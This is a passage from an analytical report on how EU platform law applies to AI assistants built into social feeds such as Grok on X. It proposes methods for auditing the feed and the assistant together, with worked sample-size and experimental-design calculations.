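By the time of Vergnolle's article, X had published three yearly risk reports under the Act without assessing Grok in any of them. Vergnolle argues that X should have done so. Based on the legal and technical links between Grok and X, Vergnolle concludes that each of the three forms in which Grok is available is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the duty to assess risks covers both. This legal argument comes from a forthcoming study, and the Commission has not yet ruled on the question.

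X's reports did address child sexual abuse material. One called it a "highly adversarial area" but rated the risk of its spread as low, reasoning that X's controls were managing it. Vergnolle objects that the reports took too narrow a view of protecting minors, focusing on age checks and children's access to the platform. Age checks don't protect a child when an adult uploads the child's photograph and asks Grok to alter it, since the child may not have an account.

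It is harder to say how the Act applies to assistants in general. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) finds that assistants used for search fall into a gap between two EU laws. The Digital Services Act mainly oversees how services handle content that users post, while the AI Act treats AI systems as products and focuses on their safety before release. Neither law fits an assistant perfectly, because it writes its own answers and keeps doing so after release.

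They also find that the rules depend on how a company offers its assistant. They compare Microsoft's Copilot embedded in the search engine Bing, Google's partly integrated Gemini and the stand-alone ChatGPT. People can use all three for much the same purpose. They recommend ongoing oversight of all three kinds of assistant for risks to public information.

If an assistant gives a voter the wrong election date, whether the platform rules apply may depend on where it answers. The case for applying them is strongest if the assistant posts the answer publicly on a large social network, where the feed can recommend it. If it answers in a private chat inside the same app, a regulator could argue that the assistant is still part of the service. If the voter uses a separate app, the platform's risk duties might not apply unless that app counts as a related system or qualifies as a very large service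 itself.

The Act's definition of a recommender raises a similar problem. It covers automated systems that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information for its users. An assistant that picks five posts to show someone seems to fit. One that summarises the same five posts is a harder case, although it also selects what the person will learn. If the summary isn't a recommendation, Article 38 might let a user turn off profiling in the feed while the assistant keeps using their profile.

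EU and US law both shield platforms, to different degrees, from liability for what their users post. Bekavac and Mayer point out that this protection does not cover a platform's own design decisions. It may not cover @grok's replies either, because although a user requests the reply, the company's model writes it and the company's account publishes it.

The EU has separately banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, under an AI Act provision that took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are the best solution when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones against X. The ban also doesn't settle whether a platform must assess what else its assistant does.

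If the Commission decides that X's risk assessment must cover Grok, it could require X to examine the assistant and the feed in the same report. Researchers would then have a stronger case for requesting data on how the two affect each other. If the assessment doesn't have to cover Grok, X could report fully on its feed under the Act and still leave out the conversations, labels and generated posts that connect the feed to the assistant.

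## How to audit the joint system

Even if a regulator made a platform assess its feed and its assistant in one report, someone would still have to test the two together. No published audit appears to have done this. Researchers have already used most of the necessary methods on one system at a time, so much of the work is combining those methods.

| Part of the audit | Established practice | Proposal for a joint system |
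|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Describing harms from a feed | Following one harm through both systems |
| Two-by-two experiment | Testing two treatments at once, as in medicine | Varying the ranking and the assistant at once |
| Test accounts | Changing an account's profile or behaviour | Changing only what it tells the assistant |
| Matched posts | Testing search engines and product choices | Comparing a ranker's scores with readers' reactions |
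| Repeated labelling | Checking whether annotators agree | Comparing new labels with those the feed used |
| Tracing data | Documenting automated decisions | Finding out why the feed showed each training example |

The results that count as failures below are proposals too. An auditor should set them for each scenario before collecting any data.

### Turning a broad risk into a testable claim

The Digital Services Act asks platforms to assess risks such as harm to public health, which are too broad to test directly. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes breaking each risk into scenarios. Auditors first study the platform and decide who should take part. They then write the scenarios, measure what happens and report the results.

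Each scenario describes the harm, who might suffer it and how the platform contributes to it. The table compares Meßmer and Degeling's TikTok example with a scenario for a joint system.

| | TikTok example | Joint system |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | An individual user | An individual user |
| Characteristics | Early twenties, in a personal crisis | Has asked the assistant about a symptom |
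| Harm | Sees too many videos about self-harm | Sees too many alarming health posts and becomes more anxious |
| Platform's part | The For You ranker | The assistant passes on the topic, and the ranker favours posts that hold attention |
| Wider effect | A worse mental health crisis among young adults | People avoid asking about symptoms, or seek care they don't need |

An auditor still has to put a number on "too many." A testable claim might be that people who ask the assistant about a symptom see at least 50% more alarming health posts over the next two weeks than similar people who ask about home repairs.

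Auditors will have more scenarios than they can test. Meßmer and Degeling advise against multiplying a harm's probability by its severity, because nobody can put a reliable number on either. They sort scenarios into high and normal priority according to how many people a harm affects, whether anyone can reverse or remedy it, and what the platform already does about it. They also recommend consulting people who may suffer harm without using the platform. For a joint system, those people would include a child in a photograph that someone asks Grok to alter.

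### Why separate audits can miss a joint harm

The feed and the assistant can each pass a separate audit without either auditor checking what the feed shows after a user talks to the assistant. One auditor may test the feed with accounts that never open the assistant and find a normal number of health posts. Another may check the assistant's replies about symptoms and find them accurate and calm.

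Meßmer and Degeling use the term "architecture audit" for an examination of how a platform's systems connect and what they do together. They warn that comparing users before and after a company connects two systems can mislead, because the news, the season and the users also change. A randomised experiment avoids this problem.

Suppose a company randomly assigns people to four groups, one for each combination of ranking (engagement-based or alternative) and assistant (on or off). Three months later, it surveys their anxiety about their health on a scale from 0 to 100. In the invented results below, the first digit after Y is 1 for engagement ranking, and the second is 1 if the assistant is on.

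| | Assistant off | Assistant on |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative ranking | Y00 = 30 | Y01 = 29 |
| Engagement ranking | Y10 = 31 | Y11 = 35 |

The interaction effect is the assistant's effect under engagement ranking minus its effect under the alternative ranking:

(Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00) = (35 − 31) − (29 − 30) = 5

When each is tested alone, the assistant lowers anxiety by one point and engagement ranking raises it by one. People with both score five points higher than people with neither, although adding the separate effects would predict no difference. An interaction can also benefit users. If Y11 were 28, the assistant would reduce anxiety more under engagement ranking than under the alternative.

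Whether the audit finds an interaction between the assistant and the ranking can depend on the scale. Suppose the assistant doubles the number of alarming posts under both rankings, from 10 to 20 under one and from 20 to 40 under the other. It adds 10 more posts under the second ranking than under the first, so the interaction effect is 10 posts. Measured as a percentage, the increase is the same under both rankings, so there is no interaction. The auditor should choose the scale in advance, and the number of posts is the better choice if each extra post does harm.

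The audit also needs to define "assistant off". Hiding the chat button stops conversations, but the language model may still label posts, and other people's generated posts still appear. The company could isolate the effect of passing conversations to the ranker by adding groups of users whose assistant works normally but whose chats never reach the ranker.

The company should also include new users, because established users may keep following accounts they found through the ranking, as Gauthier and colleagues saw on X.

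### How many people the experiment needs

Interactions are hard to detect because each estimate combines four group averages. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives the standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically strays from the truth by chance. With N people split equally among the four groups and a standard deviation of σ within each group:

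standard error of a main effect = 2σ/√N

standard error of an interaction effect = 4σ/√N

A main effect here is the average effect of the assistant across both rankings, or of the ranking with and without the assistant. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. For this, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. An effect of 0.05 SD therefore requires:

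main effect: N = (2.8 × 2 / 0.05)² ≈ 12,600

interaction effect: N = (2.8 × 4 / 0.05)² ≈ 50,200

These totals use 2.802, the unrounded multiple. Other questions need different numbers of people:

| Effect to detect | Total users |
|---|---|
| Assistant's average effect, 0.05 SD | 12,600 |
| Assistant's effect under engagement ranking only, 0.05 SD | 25,100 |
| Interaction effect, 0.05 SD | 50,200 |
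| Interaction effect, 0.025 SD | 201,000 |

The last row is 16 times the first, which is where Gelman's title comes from. Gelman assumes that an interaction is often about half the size of the main effect. In the invented anxiety scores the interaction is larger than either main effect, so the factor of 16 is a planning assumption that doesn't fit every case.

An experiment that is too small can also overestimate an interaction. If a company recruits just enough people to detect a main effect and the interaction is half as large, it has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Gelman calculates that the statistically significant estimates would on average be more than three times the true size.

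*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) recounts a decades-long dispute among medical researchers over whether they can safely ignore interactions when they use one factorial trial to test two treatments efficiently. The *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* advises researchers to decide beforehand whether they want that efficiency or want to measure the interaction, because one trial generally cannot do both well. The reason to run such an experiment on a joint system is to measure the interaction.

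Outsiders would struggle to recruit enough people. Stray and colleagues had 9,386 participants and found a combined effect of 0.027 SD on affective polarisation. Detecting an interaction of that size would take about 172,000 participants, but that is only about 0.017% of the users on a platform with a billion.

Low use of the assistant would increase the number of people the test needs. If only one person in five opens it and the others are unaffected, an interaction of 0.25 SD among users becomes 0.05 SD across everyone. The company should still compare everyone assigned to each group, since people who choose to use an assistant differ from those who don't. It can reduce the sample by also surveying everyone at the start. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the number of people needed.

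### When people in different groups affect each other

These calculations assume that one person's group assignment does not affect another person's outcome. On a social network it often does, because people who have the assistant can publish generated posts that are seen by friends who don't have it.

Suppose generated posts make up 10% of a person's feed if none of their friends has the assistant and 30% if all of them do. If the company gives the assistant to a random half of users, about half of each person's friends will have it. Users with and without the assistant will then both see about 20% generated posts, so the experiment will find no difference, even though giving everyone the assistant would raise the share from 10% to 30%.

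The company can reduce this problem by assigning whole groups of connected people together. Suppose 80% of each person's friends are in the same group, and half of the remaining 20% have the assistant. For someone with the assistant, 90% of friends also have it, and 28% of the posts they see are generated. For someone without it, 10% of friends have it, and 12% of the posts they see are generated. The experiment now measures 16 of the 20 points. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how Meta has formed such groups by detecting communities in its social network, and LinkedIn has also used clusters of connected members.

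Grouping makes the estimates noisier, as *Differences-in-Neighbors for Network Interference in Experiments* (2025) explains. People in one group resemble each other, so 100 of them provide less information than 100 strangers. If 1% of the variation in anxiety lies between groups of 100 people, the sample for the interaction effect grows to:

50,200 × (1 + 99 × 0.01) ≈ 100,000

With groups of 1,000, it would be about 552,000. *Causal clustering* (Viviano, Lei and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to choose between group and individual assignment by comparing the worst errors each could produce. Individual assignment makes sense if the company is studying how a user's private chat changes their own feed. Group assignment is usually safer for generated posts or public replies, which friends see.

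People can also affect strangers through training data. If the ranker trains on everyone's reactions, it may learn from people with the assistant that generated recipes do well, then show more of them to people without the assistant. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias". It reports signs of this bias in a test on a large recommender, in which some countries received a version that promoted recent content. Among the other countries, users engaged more with the content the new version promoted where their past consumption was most like that of users in the test countries.

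One remedy is to train a separate ranker on each group's data. In a two-by-two experiment, this means four rankers, each with less data than the usual one. Brennan and colleagues warn that less data can harm some versions more than others, especially if the groups differ in size. The company can make the four groups the same size and leave everyone else out of the comparison. It should still let the ranker and the assistant learn from each other within a group, because that feedback loop is part of what the audit measures.

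### Test accounts that tell the assistant something

Researchers can create accounts that behave identically, tell the assistant something different from each one, and record what each feed shows. They can do this without the company's help.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, provide a model. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days around and after the 2024 US election. GPT-4o decided whether each account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on, based on one of 14 fixed descriptions of a person. Accounts with the same description differed only in the age, gender or location that X could observe or infer. The researchers measured:

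Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome, such as the share of toxic posts, and E is its average. The behavior rule π stays the same while the information given to the platform changes from s₀ to s₁. In a test of a joint system, s₁ could be a question to the assistant about a lump in the neck, and s₀ could be an equally long question about a dripping tap.

Every account would first browse for a week without using the assistant. Researchers would then randomly choose which question each account asks the assistant and record two more weeks of posts. Reviewers who don't know which question an account asked would count the posts about thyroid problems. Counting ads too would test Meta's promise not to use conversations about health to choose ads.

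This avoids the difficulty Nadia had in telling from her own feed whether Meta had used her chat. If one post in 500 is about thyroid problems, 20 accounts that each see 200 posts a day for two weeks will together see about 112 of them. If the chat doubles that rate, another 20 accounts that had the chat will see about 224. If posts appeared independently, that gap would be about six times its standard error. Real accounts vary more, so researchers should use more than 20 per group.

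The platform would fail if the accounts that asked about the lump saw at least 50% more thyroid posts and a 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

A positive result could also come from tracking outside the platform. In *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, Rijo (2026) reports that most of the chatbots tested by the Spanish research institute IMDEA passed chat titles or links to outside tracking services. Rejecting cookies left 80.8% of the third-party services active. Meta also uses people's activity on other companies' websites to personalise feeds and AI answers, as Gangwar describes. Researchers should therefore keep the test accounts away from other sites, except for some accounts that put the same question to an unconnected chatbot. If the feeds of those accounts change too, the platform's own assistant may not be the cause.

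A negative result can be wrong if the platform recognises the test accounts and treats them differently, or suspends them. Morosini and colleagues added human-like pauses and matched each account's internet address to its supposed location. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reports losing only one account, after its address appeared to be outside the United States.

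Averages can also hide an effect. In the X study, changing age, gender or location made little difference overall, but it raised some kinds of content for certain personas and lowered them for others. A test of chats should therefore include several kinds of user. New accounts might exaggerate the effect of a chat, since the ranker has little other data on them.

### Matched human and generated posts

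To test whether a ranker has a source preference, a company could take 1,000 human posts and have a language model rewrite each one with the same facts and a similar length. Reviewers would discard pairs in which one version is clearly better or the meaning has changed. The ranker would then score both versions for the same readers, and the company would show each reader only one version, chosen at random.

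Dai's team and Laurito's used matched texts to study search and product choice. A feed also has readers whose reactions the company can compare with the ranker's predictions, as in this invented example:

| | Human version | Generated version |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 5% | 6% |
| Readers who liked it, if the ranker has a source preference | 5% | 5% |
| Readers who liked it, if readers prefer the generated version | 5% | 6% |

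The ranker fails the test if it predicts a larger advantage for generated posts than readers' reactions support. About 8,200 views of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 6%, if the views are independent. The test requires access to the ranker's scores and control over which version people see, so the company would have to run it or give researchers that access and control.

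The rewrites may not resemble what people post. A matched pair about a family holiday does not show how the ranker treats a spam account that publishes 500 generated videos a day. The test can also miss a preference that appears only later. A ranker might score two new posts equally, then promote the generated one after a few early likes, so the company should repeat the scoring after an hour and after a day.

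### Repeated labelling of the same posts

A language model may label the same post differently from one run to the next, just as GPT-4o's profiles of users changed between runs in the study by Park and colleagues. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code reuses stored labels, so one unlucky label could keep affecting a post's reach.

An auditor could draw 1,000 posts at random, including some the platform has removed, and run the labelling model ten times on each. Human reviewers would label the same posts using the company's written definitions. The auditor would then compare each post's stored label, the ten new ones and the human judgement. To do this, the auditor would need the prompt, the exact model version and the stored labels.

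A model can label some posts at random and still show high agreement between runs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 posts are clear cases and the model flags each of the other 100 as spam half the time. Any two runs will agree on about 950 posts, or 95%, but chance decides whether those 100 posts reach strangers. A reasonable rule would fail the model if the stored label differs from the most common new label for more than 2% of posts. The model should also fail if it wrongly flags harmless posts in one language, or from one political side, twice as often as others.

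The human labels are essential because a model can be consistently wrong. A model that flags every post in Welsh as spam would give them the same label on every run. A company can also make repeated runs match by always taking the model's most probable answer, which hides the model's uncertainty. The auditor can reveal some of that uncertainty by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing "my sister" with "my brother", and checking whether the label changes.

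### Tracing a sample of training data

To test for the feedback loops between the two systems, an auditor would randomly select 1,000 platform posts from the assistant's training data and 1,000 recorded reactions from the ranker's. For each post or reaction, the company would have to show who or what made the post, why the feed showed it, which version of the ranker was running and why the company chose that post or reaction for training.

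The method builds on what Bekavac and Mayer, citing earlier work, call "decision provenance", which means tracing the information that led to a decision and what the decision then affected. It requires access to both training data and old ranking logs, which is deeper access than any other test needs.

Suppose 20% of the posts on a platform are generated but 27% of the sampled training posts are. The margin of error for a sample of 1,000 is just under three percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the company had sampled posts in proportion to views, a bias in the ranker toward generated posts could be carrying over to the assistant through its training data. The company would fail if it could not explain such a gap, could not trace at least 95% of the sample, or had used posts from people who had opted out.

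Even if none of the 1,000 sampled posts came from someone who had opted out, the true share could still be as high as 0.3%, or three million posts in a training set of a billion. The audit would also count generated posts as human-written if nobody recognised them. The sample shows which posts the company trained on, but not how much each one changed the model. To measure that, the company would have to train a smaller model with and without the posts in question.

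### Records a platform should keep

Most of these tests depend on information that a company might overwrite within days. A minimum set of records would include:

| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Ranking targets and weights, with dates | Whether a change in the feed followed a change in what the company rewarded |
| Reward signals for each version of the assistant | Whether users' approval or time in the app influenced training |
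| Prompts and instructions, with dates | Which instructions were active when the assistant gave an answer |
| Stored labels, with the model and prompt behind them | Why a post lost reach |
| Data passed between the assistant and the ranker | Whether a conversation could have affected a feed |
| The source of training examples and the reason for choosing them | Whether the two systems are training on each other's output |
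| Experiment groups and long-term holdouts | Whether effects grow, fade or appear only after months |

Dates matter because an assistant's instructions can change within a day. xAI said the old instructions behind Grok's antisemitic replies were active for about 16 hours, so a monthly copy of its prompts could have missed them. Bekavac and Mayer also ask for the settings used in each experiment group, since two people can get different rankings from the same code.

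A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users kept off a feature so that the company can measure its effect. Twitter set one up when it introduced its personalised feed in 2016. Knott and colleagues describe the resulting study, which compared more than 11 million users who still had chronological feeds with over 46 million who had personalised ones. The holdout let the company study the algorithm's effects on political content years after its launch.

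The company could keep a small random group in each cell of the two-by-two design for several years. People in the holdouts would still see posts by users who have the assistant, so comparing the groups would not measure the assistant's full effect on the network. Users should be free to leave, and the company should keep counting anyone who leaves as part of their original group. Otherwise, the comparison would include only people who were content to stay.

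### Privacy, trade secrets, gaming and cost

Privacy is the strongest reason to keep fewer records, because a complete log linking people's conversations to their feeds would be dangerous if it leaked. For most purposes the company could record a broad topic, the date and the version of each model, and delete the text. Auditors who need the text could read a small sample on the company's own computers and take away only totals. Auditors could not trace chats in the private mode that Meta has promised for Muse, but Meta could not train on them either.

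Trade secrets are a weaker objection to the tests than to publishing code, because a company can give an auditor its ranking weights in confidence and publish only the interaction effect. Knott and colleagues supported a 2022 plan by the US and New Zealand governments, Twitter and Microsoft to try out technology for studying data without exposing it, but they thought researchers would still need to talk to the engineers who run the systems.

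Both users and companies can game an audit. A company could publish exact prompts and cut-offs late, or show them only to auditors, to keep them from spammers. A company that knows the test question is about a lump in the neck could block that phrase without changing how it handles other health topics. Auditors should therefore publish the scenario but choose the wording at random from a secret list. Meßmer and Degeling give the example of a platform that bans certain hashtags about self-harm. A later audit that counts those hashtags will show an improvement even if people have moved to new ones.

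A university team can afford to run test accounts, which need internet addresses, software and people to check the labels. The two-by-two experiment would be too expensive for outsiders, but a large platform already has the software to assign users and measure the results. It would also have to pay for surveys and separate rankers, and might lose some advertising revenue.

### Who should run the tests

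| | Outside testing | Vetted research access | Company-run experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Independent researchers | Researchers approved under the law | The company's staff |
| Most useful for | Checking what the live feed shows | Explaining why it shows it | Measuring effects on real users |
| Main weakness | Artificial accounts or unrepresentative volunteers | Depends on which records the company kept | The company can choose the question and withhold the answer |
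| Best suited to | Test accounts | Repeated labelling, tracing data | Two-by-two experiment, matched posts |

Outsiders can already run large tests. For example, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) studied who sees ads on the cheaper versions of that assistant. But outsiders cannot switch off one link between a platform's components and leave the rest running, so they can rarely tell which component caused a change.

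Knott and colleagues reviewed both kinds of research and concluded that companies' own experiments give far better evidence about how a recommender affects people. A company can include any user, assign them at random and observe everything they do on the platform. Every company in the review was already studying its recommender's effects, but the researchers knew of only one published study of this kind, Twitter's.

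They proposed that outsiders help design the experiments and companies run them, which would suit a joint system well. Researchers could begin with test accounts, which need no permission, and use any change they find as the basis for a specific request for records. The researchers and the regulator would then fix the scenario, the outcome and the threshold for failure before the company ran the two-by-two experiment. Approved researchers would need each user's assignment and results, with names removed, to repeat the analysis. The company should also have to publish the result, whatever it is.
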